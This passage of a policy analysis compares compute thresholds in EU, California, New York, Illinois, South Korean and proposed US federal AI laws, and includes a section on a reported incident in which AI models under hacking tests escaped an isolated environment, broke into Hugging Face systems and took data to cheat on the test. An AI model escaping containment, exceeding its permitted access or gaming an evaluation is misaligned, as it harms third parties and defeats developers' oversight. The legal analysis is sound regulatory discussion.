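They would be much slower to lower the threshold, because that would bring many older, harmless models back into scope. They would rather use other tools to catch dangerous models trained with less compute, and they point out that the Commission can already designate individual models. This approach relies heavily on that power, which depends on someone noticing the right model in time.

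The weakest part of the case for 10²⁶ is the claim that the models below it are probably safe. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood. Their argument about workload is stronger. Even if some of those models are dangerous, an office with too many models to examine might miss them anyway.

The change would mainly help companies that build general-purpose models. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk.

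### The threshold in 2026

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) described an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. According to the note, the Commission would postpone work on the criteria for systemic risk.

Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. He saw a conflict between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable for companies. The threshold appears to have still been 10²⁵ FLOP in early December 2026.

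Meanwhile, the AI Office began enforcement. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, a duty that begins at the lower compute threshold.

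Leaving the higher threshold unchanged also has a drawback. A company that finishes a general-purpose model in late 2026 with as much training compute as a leading 2024 model must still notify the Commission. It must then either take on the full set of duties permanently or meet them while it argues that its model is out of date.

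## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53 and the incident it did not cover

California's legislators have passed two bills by State Senator Scott Wiener that use the executive order's general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024 and signed Senate Bill 53 a year later. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties at the same threshold, so comparing the bills is a good test of how much the burden of a false positive depends on the duties imposed.

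### SB 1047's trigger and duties

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and passed a separate compute threshold. Developers would have calculated these costs from the average market price of cloud computing, and the dollar amounts would have risen with inflation every year.

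At the 2024 prices used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million, so $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶. The two conditions started close together, but they would have moved apart as chips improved. If the number of operations per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the compute that $100 million buys is

C(t) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ × 2^(t/2.1)

where t is the number of years after 2024. By 2031 that would be about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a model trained with less would have escaped the bill on cost alone. This deals with the worry that a fixed threshold will gradually catch universities, since a university that can't find $100 million now is unlikely to find it in 2031. But the effective threshold would have risen every year without anyone checking whether the models it released were safe.

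SB 1047 would have imposed far heavier duties than the reporting that Executive Order 14110 required. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, give the state's Attorney General access to it, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep a model out of use if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that developers would also have needed a "kill switch" to shut a model down and would have faced clearer legal liability for harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that the bill would have put obligations on auditors and on companies that provide computing power.

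A committee of the California Assembly insisted that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because they would affect only models that cost over $100 million to train. That condition kept the number of affected developers small, but the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would still have faced every requirement.

### Open models and university research

Critics feared that SB 1047 would stifle innovation and crush the open-source AI community, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. One of the most prominent was Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

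Few universities could have spent $100 million on a training run, so academics had more reason to worry about the models they download than about their own. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but not copies that other people have saved. If a law holds the developer responsible for those copies, its safest course is to stop publishing the parameters. University groups that study or adapt open models would then lose access to new ones, even though the law imposed no duty on these groups.

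In 2024 this was a worry about future models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was well below the threshold, so scientists could have kept using it even if the bill had become law. A successor trained with several times as much compute would have exceeded the threshold.

### The veto

Newsom called SB 1047 "well-intentioned" but did not think it was the best way to protect the public. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), his main objection was that it targeted all large models regardless of risk, instead of high-risk models of every size. In his veto message, quoted in a later California Assembly committee analysis, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. StateScoop's Fox-Sowell reports that Newsom also feared the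 bill would drive talent and investment out of the state.

Newsom objected to both false positives and false negatives. A rule for high-risk models of every size would in principle reduce both, but someone would first have to determine which small models are high-risk. SB 1047 would not have covered a university laboratory's protein model trained with 10²² FLOP, but under such a rule the laboratory might have to prove that its model was safe.

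After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The experts agreed that size alone was not enough. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, they proposed combining compute with measures such as benchmark results and the number of commercial users, and updating the thresholds as technology changes.

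Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, had commented on a draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They compared a compute threshold to a 65-mile-an-hour speed limit, which is somewhat arbitrary but still useful. They thought that arguments about where to set the threshold often distracted from better ways to spare particular developers. A law could exclude some groups, give them fewer duties, or exempt a model that had been in use for months without contributing to the risk in question. SB 53 gives smaller developers fewer duties but has no procedure for exempting a model based on its record.

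### SB 53 and the cost of a false positive

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total.

SB 53 covers only general-purpose models, so it avoids some false positives that SB 1047 would have produced. The imaginary weather service trained its forecasting model on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its chips would have cost about $140 million. SB 1047 would have imposed every duty on the service because it applied to any AI model above its two thresholds. SB 53 imposes none, because a model that predicts only the weather is not a foundation model. The biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 fall outside SB 53 for the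 same reason, and they are also far below its compute threshold.

Scientists who adapt someone else's frontier model also seem to be outside the law, which defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records would use a tiny fraction of that compute.

The duties of developers above 10²⁶ operations depend on revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

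| | SB 1047 | SB 53, revenue up to $500 million | SB 53, revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written protocol, open to the Attorney General | None | Published framework that the developer must follow and review yearly |
| On release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish basic facts about the model | Also publish summaries of risk assessments |
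| Outside audit | Every year | None | None, but the framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Risks from internal use | Not the subject of a separate report | No regular report | Summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, even smaller frontier developers must publish a report that gives their website and a way to contact them, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Most companies already include this information in the document they release with a model, and that document satisfies the requirement. Smaller developers must also report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and respect whistleblowers'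 rights. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that does not publish its report breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

Suppose a medical start-up with $50 million in revenue spends $140 million of its investors' money on a harmless general-purpose model for doctors, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under SB 1047, the start-up would have had to pay an auditor every year, write a safety protocol and build a way to shut the model down. Under SB 53, it has to publish a web page and give the relevant staff a notice of their rights. The model is a false positive under both laws, but complying with SB 53 costs the start-up very little.

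According to a September 2025 analysis by a California Assembly committee, the bill's supporters loosened it further in the legislature to satisfy opponents. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and limited the bill to models above the compute threshold. When the Governor of California (2025) signed the bill, he presented it as a way to build public trust while continuing to encourage innovation.

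Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still objected that the law could make compliance hard for smaller firms and entrench the largest ones. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, told Fortune (2025) that such concerns were "overblown", because a tiny start-up can't pay the hundreds of millions of dollars that training a covered model costs. Renting enough chips to reach the threshold would cost less than that, but he is right that tiny start-ups can't afford it and that the law requires little of them.

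However, the revenue test measures what a developer can afford, which does not determine how safe its model is. If the medical start-up's model could help someone make a biological weapon, SB 53 would still not require the start-up to assess that risk. The legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need another law.

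The revenue test may also fail to protect universities. SB 53 has no exemption for academic research, and large research universities take in billions of dollars a year. If a court treated that income as gross revenue, a university that trained a general-purpose model above the threshold would be a large frontier developer, with the same duties as OpenAI. No university is likely to train such a model soon. But although SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047, it is broader in this respect because it dropped the $100 million cost condition, which would have kept universities out even as chips became cheaper.

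### The yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the bill's scope by regulation, but legislators removed that power, so changing the threshold will require a new law.

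SB 1047 was more flexible about compute, because it would have let a state agency set the compute figures by regulation from 2027. Arnold and Bernardo complain that the final draft allowed no updates to its scope except for inflation, but that is true only of the dollar amounts.

The department must aim to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of AI development. The threshold would then tend to rise and older models would no longer be covered, as in the Joint Research Centre's proposal for Europe. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how simple the test is, whether outsiders can verify the result, and what federal law and international standards use. It must hear from academics and the open-source community. SB 53 does not require it to find out how many of the covered models proved harmless or what the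 duties cost their developers, although both would help it judge whether the threshold is too low.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, SB 53 did not cover an incident of the kind it seemed designed to address. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that it did not plan to release. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. They then used other flaws and login credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and obtained information that would let them cheat on the test. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails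 because it believed they could not get out.

California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener responded that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

"Reporting threshold" is easy to misread because SB 53 also has a compute threshold. Press accounts also differ on what developers must report. Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, listed autonomous cyberattacks among the reportable incidents. If that were right, the state's answer would be baffling. CalMatters wrote that the law covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". Neither summary quite matches the text of SB 53, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

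| Incident that a frontier developer must report | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The right kind of event, but apparently far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known deaths or injuries |
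| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

As the second row shows, the confusion over cyberattacks arises because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the definition also requires a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An autonomous attack that steals some test answers does far too little damage to qualify.

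The last kind of incident, which CalMatters leaves out, requires no injury or damage. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but this exclusion may not apply because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability. A lawyer could argue that the models deceived their developer by secretly leaving their test environment to cheat. OpenAI could reply that breaking through a flawed server is hacking rather than deception, or that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It is unclear how the state dealt with this part of the definition. The state's conclusion is reasonable, but the law can be read differently.

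No evidence suggests that the compute threshold excluded the attack from SB 53. The two models' training compute is unclear, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that both exceeded 10²⁶ operations. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company responded in August 2026 by asking the state to change the duties on "frontier models" so that developers must monitor them for serious incidents during training and testing. The law also covers incidents from internal use, so the prototype was not excluded for being unreleased.

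The definition of a reportable incident would therefore have excluded the attack by itself, whatever the models' training compute. A lower compute threshold, which Anthropic has called for in the federal debate, would not have made the attack reportable. SB 1047 did not have a lower threshold either. If Wiener is right that the bill would have worked better, the reason must be its audits, shutdown requirement and other duties.

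SB 53 apparently covered the right developer but did not require it to report the event, so this failure was different from a false negative at the compute threshold. The change that lightened the burden on harmless models covered by mistake also reduced what regulators could learn about dangerous ones.

The compute threshold could still matter in a later case. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models below 10²⁶ operations but does not require it. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold may be able to carry out a similar attack, and its developer would not have to report it even if legislators had widened the definition of an incident.

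California could also respond through laws other than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta wants a court to order monitoring and secure testing and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports. Neither legal claim depends on training compute, but both come after the harm, whereas SB 53 was supposed to give the state early warning.

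### Two reports in November 2026

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published an assessment of SB 53 on 10 November. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls the law a critical first step that should not be the last, and argues that its main value is the evidence it produces. Because governments that act too early may lock in bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed, the paper supports having companies disclose what they know and letting public bodies check it. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years.

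They also want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents, and the Hugging Face case suggests it does not. Some of the people involved have since joined companies the law regulates. Cuéllar, a co-author who also helped lead the 2025 working group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds discussed earlier, served on the advisory group and is now at OpenAI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning AEI, likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

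Newsom had already gone further in September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend independent checks on AI companies, a kill switch, and wider reporting of cases where developers lose control of their models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November, announced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

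The report recommends that California license auditors to test AI models, set safety standards, and give officials the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, supports the plan and adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. That would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

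The list of recommendations that CalMatters published includes no change to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and no specific exemption for small or academic developers. It is unclear whether the state wants to keep the threshold or is leaving it to the Department of Technology's review. Wiblin describes the new standards and audits as applying to large frontier companies, which suggests that the revenue test would continue to exempt most small developers from the heaviest duties.

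Incident reporting could affect small laboratories more, because SB 53 already requires it from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A small laboratory above the compute threshold might have two days to report any loss of control. Safety researchers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving to study them, so unless the definition of loss of control excludes such experiments, useful research could produce many pointless reports.

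One recommendation uses compute in a new way, by having developers report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share they give to AI systems that do AI research. The state could then cap that share. Companies would remain free to spend compute on medicine or climate science. But Wiblin points out that companies might relabel AI research as something else, and a definition broad enough to prevent that could also cover a laboratory that uses AI agents to build a better protein model.

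The plan might also help academic researchers directly. SB 53 provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but planning for it depended on money that legislators had to approve separately. The report proposes to fund the cluster with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors.

None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers. According to Wiblin, a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could bring it into force sooner with a two-thirds majority or in a special session.

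## New York, Illinois and South Korea: exemptions and added conditions

New York and Illinois have followed California in regulating developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same number. Each of these laws adds exemptions or conditions to the compute threshold to limit who bears the burden, and these additions protect different people.

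| | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, foundation models only | Same as New York | At least 10²⁶ operations |
| Added condition | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Same as New York | Advanced technology and a significant risk to safety and rights |
| Universities | Exempt for academic research, if in New York | No exception in the definitions of a developer | No separate test for universities in the trigger |
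| Largest fine | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 30 million won (about $20,300) |
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 22 January 2026 |

### New York's two versions

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor negotiated changes before signing it that December, and those changes became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

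As first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) resembled California's SB 1047. It covered any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the smaller model cost more than $5 million in compute. It imposed duties only on developers who had spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. They would have had to publish a safety protocol and could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

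The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) uses SB 53's definitions instead. It covers only foundation models and drops the cost condition and the ban on risky releases. The duties largely follow SB 53, and the heavier ones apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. But New York gives every frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and help pay for the state office that administers the law. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

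Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as narrowing the group of large developers, but it also adds some organisations to that group. A start-up that has spent $150 million on compute but earns little would no longer be included. A rich organisation that reaches 10²⁶ operations for $60 million would have been exempt under the first version and now has the full set of duties.

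The amendment also narrowed what developers must report. The first version included incidents in which a model acted on its own without a user's request, or a developer's controls critically failed, if the incident gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An event like the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. The final version copies SB 53's four kinds of incident, so it has the same gap that the attack exposed in SB 53.

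### The university exemption

In the first version, accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. The final version keeps those words but limits the exemption to institutions in New York state and to research "regarding artificial intelligence models".

The second limit could cause trouble for medical research. A computer scientist who trains a model to study how it reasons is clearly doing research regarding AI models, but the state could argue that a cancer specialist who trains one to study tumours is instead doing research with an AI model. A court might well side with the specialist, but the question would not have come up under the first version.

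The final version also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share a computing centre, and does not limit this exemption to academic research.

This kind of exemption protects a class of developer regardless of what its models can do. Suppose a New York university trains a foundation model as part of its research, someone steals the parameters, and people die as a result. A company would have to report the incident within 72 hours, but the university would not, because the exemption removes every duty in the Act, including incident reporting, which is the least burdensome and most useful.

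New York's exemption for accredited colleges does not cover other research organisations. Evo 2 and ESM3 are far too small to need an exemption there, but neither came from universities alone. If legislators lowered the threshold enough to cover such models, the exemption would still leave out much of this kind of work.

For now the exemption makes little difference, because hardly any university can afford to train a model above the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of such models in 2026.

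### Illinois and the revenue test

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI. The act has the same trigger and $500 million revenue test as New York's law, but its definitions of a developer make no exception for universities.

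Illinois makes a small allowance for research. A developer must publish a report when it "deploys" a model, but giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can research it does not count as deployment. A company can therefore let a university study an unreleased model without publishing the report first. New York's definition of deployment excludes only development and evaluation.

The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Each year the developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

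The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's transparency rules, including its own safety framework, but does not have to report whether the model is dangerous. So a large developer with a harmless model would pay for an audit every year, even after a perfect result.

Whether a developer faces this expense depends on its revenue. The revenue test is easy to apply because a developer knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and nobody has to judge the model. The test protects small firms and most non-profit laboratories. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the heavier duties by training its models in a subsidiary that earns nothing.

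As in California, a rich private university could count as a large developer under the test if it trained a covered model. A state university might be exempt, because both New York and Illinois define a developer as a "person", and the list of persons ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that the laws do not cover public bodies. If so, the University of Illinois could train a covered model without any of the duties that would apply to the private University of Chicago.

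### South Korea's added conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect in January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT set the threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10²⁶ or more cumulative operations. (The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* wrongly gives the figure as operations per second.) Operators of such systems may have to write a risk-management plan and protect users throughout the system's life.

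In South Korea, compute is apparently only one of three conditions. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a high-performance system must exceed the compute threshold, use cutting-edge technology and present a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. Lawyers don't entirely agree on whether all three are needed. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the drafts as covering systems above 10²⁶ FLOP "or otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk. But another passage from Baker Botts describes the draft safety notice as using both compute and risk criteria, which fits DLA Piper's account, so the reading that requires all three has more support.

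Adding conditions to a law's definition narrows the group of models it covers if a model must meet all of them, and widens the group if any one is enough. When all are required, compute becomes necessary but not sufficient, and false positives fall. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations "or" at a cost above $100 million. At the 2024 prices used earlier, a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $84 million. The Illinois bill would have covered that model on compute alone, while New York's first version, which joined the same two conditions with "and", would not have.

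ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), written while the decree was still a draft, called the law's compute thresholds "blunt" and argued for oversight based on performance. The risk condition partly meets that criticism, but applying it takes judgement. The imaginary weather service's forecasting model can't help anyone build a weapon, but people could die if it missed a storm, and whether that counts as a significant risk to users' safety is a matter of judgement. The developer may have to decide before the model exists, and has an obvious interest in deciding that the risk is low.

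South Korea's government has set up a support desk to help companies work out whether the law covers them, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The article reports that companies are fined only if they ignore an order to correct a violation. According to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, companies can also be fined for not telling users that a service uses AI or not appointing a representative in the country. On either account, a developer that neglects the safety duties for high-performance AI would get an order before a fine.

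The government also announced a grace period for fines, which officials said they might extend depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The delay saves little for a developer that can pay for 10²⁶ operations, since the largest fine is about 0.03% of the cost of a $70 million training run. According to DLA Piper, the minister can also order a company to suspend or correct its activities. Such an order could cost the developer far more than a fine.

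When the ministry published the draft decree in September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the standard, though the government expected some to meet it soon.

### A medical consortium with a company's computers

Suppose that in 2027 a private university in New York and another in Illinois train a medical model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They train it on general text as well as medical papers and scans, and it can answer questions, draft letters and suggest diagnoses, so it counts as a foundation model. A cloud company with billions of dollars in revenue lends them the computers for free.

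New York's first version would probably not have covered this project, even without the university exemption. It valued compute at market prices, so borrowing the computers would not have reduced the counted cost. The training run would have cost $140 million at 2024 prices, but if the number of operations per dollar kept doubling every 2.1 years, it would cost about $52 million in 2027, well below the $100 million condition.

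Under the laws that take effect in January 2027, the outcome depends on who counts as the developer. Each university in the table has $3 billion in revenue.

| Developer | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The New York university | Exempt, if this is research "regarding" AI models | All duties, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| The Illinois university | All duties | All duties, with yearly audits from 2028 |
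| A separate non-profit with revenue of $40 million | Lighter duties only | Lighter duties only |
| The company | All duties | All duties, with yearly audits from 2028 |

The scientists, the data and the model are the same in every row. The universities' lawyers would probably advise them to set up the non-profit. The non-profit can't use New York's exemption because it is not an accredited college, but its revenue is too low for the heavier duties to apply, as long as nobody with a large income controls it. If the company appointed most of the board, the non-profit would become its affiliate, and the company's revenue would count.

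A company that only lends computers to universities probably isn't a developer. If its engineers also run the training, its status is less clear, because New York and Illinois both define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". An attorney general could argue that the company and the universities are together one developer. Even if that argument failed, the company might write safety conditions into its contract with the universities. UIDP, which works on collaboration between universities and industry, expects a federal bill with the same revenue test to affect universities this way, through research agreements.

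In South Korea, the universities' status and revenue wouldn't determine whether the law covers them. It applies to AI businesses when they provide a system, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), so the universities could argue that it doesn't cover a model they use only for experiments, as they could under the EU's research exclusion. If they offered the model to hospitals in Seoul, it would meet the compute condition, and a tool that suggests diagnoses could well meet the risk condition. But a model of this size may no longer be cutting-edge by 2027, and failing that condition alone would exclude it.

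New York's exemption leaves a larger gap when a model changes hands. Suppose the New York university trains the model alone, as exempt research, and then sells it to a company that offers it to hospitals across the country. The final RAISE Act defines a frontier developer by who trained the model. The university is exempt and the company didn't train the model, so it seems nobody would have to publish a report on it or tell the state about a serious incident.

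Legislators had dealt with this in the first version by treating a buyer who acquired full rights to a model as its large developer, but the amendment dropped that clause. The clause applied only if the seller kept no rights, so a university could have avoided it by granting an exclusive licence instead of selling. Placing the duties on whoever first supplies the model outside research would cover both the sale and the licence, and the university could still experiment without filing anything.

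## The 2026 dispute over a federal threshold

By the autumn of 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI, but two ways of choosing which models to regulate were competing in Washington. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, applied only to very large companies. The Trump administration looked at what models could do and had no compute threshold. In June, it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of its newest models.

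### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) set out its proposal in June in a document called *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would cover a developer when

C > 10²⁵ FLOP, and either R > $500 million or S > $1 billion

where C is the compute needed to train one of its models, R is its annual revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, and S is its annual spending on AI research and development. A developer has to pass the compute test and at least one of the two money tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* expected this to cover Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

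Anthropic's revenue test is less likely to cover universities than the tests in California, New York and Illinois, because it counts only revenue from AI, while those laws count all of a developer's revenue. Hardly any university could come near the AI revenue threshold or the one for research spending. The two universities in the medical consortium described earlier would have no duties, even without an academic exemption or a separate non-profit. But if a drug company trained a protein model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and earned $600 million from a medicine designed with it, a regulator would have to decide whether that revenue was "AI-derived", a term the framework doesn't define.

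Covered developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish a safety framework, certify every year that they had followed it, and publish a risk report every six months. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, guard their models against theft, and let an independent evaluator examine their risk assessments. These requirements go considerably further than California's. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

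One of these duties includes a capability test. A developer would have to publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and test results, only if the model was materially more capable than the developer's earlier models in one of the four areas, or had materially weaker safeguards. If Google trained a weather model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the model would be far above the compute threshold but would probably not need a system card. If Google offered it to the public, the half-yearly risk report would have to cover it, perhaps in a sentence.

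Medical usefulness would not exempt a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that the capabilities that speed up drug discovery can also make it cheaper to develop dangerous viruses. However, the framework would have a government agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year. It also suggests that a capability-based threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

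### The draft bill and its rival

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the bill represented the framework's proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also relies on the framework for the revenue and spending tests.

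The draft is much more specific than the framework about when the government may block a model. CNA reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, which is over 50 people dead or badly hurt or over $1 billion in damage. Only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control count as causes. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Evaluators registered with Commerce would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

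The framework had listed wider options, including one that would let an agency stop a company from releasing further models if its reports were missing or its evaluator had too little time or access.

*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, from the newsletter thezvi, collected reactions from people who had read the draft, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who called the bar for blocking a model "absurdly high". He says that Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider how a restriction would harm the developer and others. The második requirement matters for research because it would let a judge consider a hospital or laboratory that depends on the model. Calvin objects that the bill names no considerations on the other side, such as the people a dangerous model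 might hurt.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. He also saw a respectable reason for the weakness, which was that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse a broad power to shut models down.

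The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and sorts developers into three tiers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending and contains roughly five companies. These companies would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

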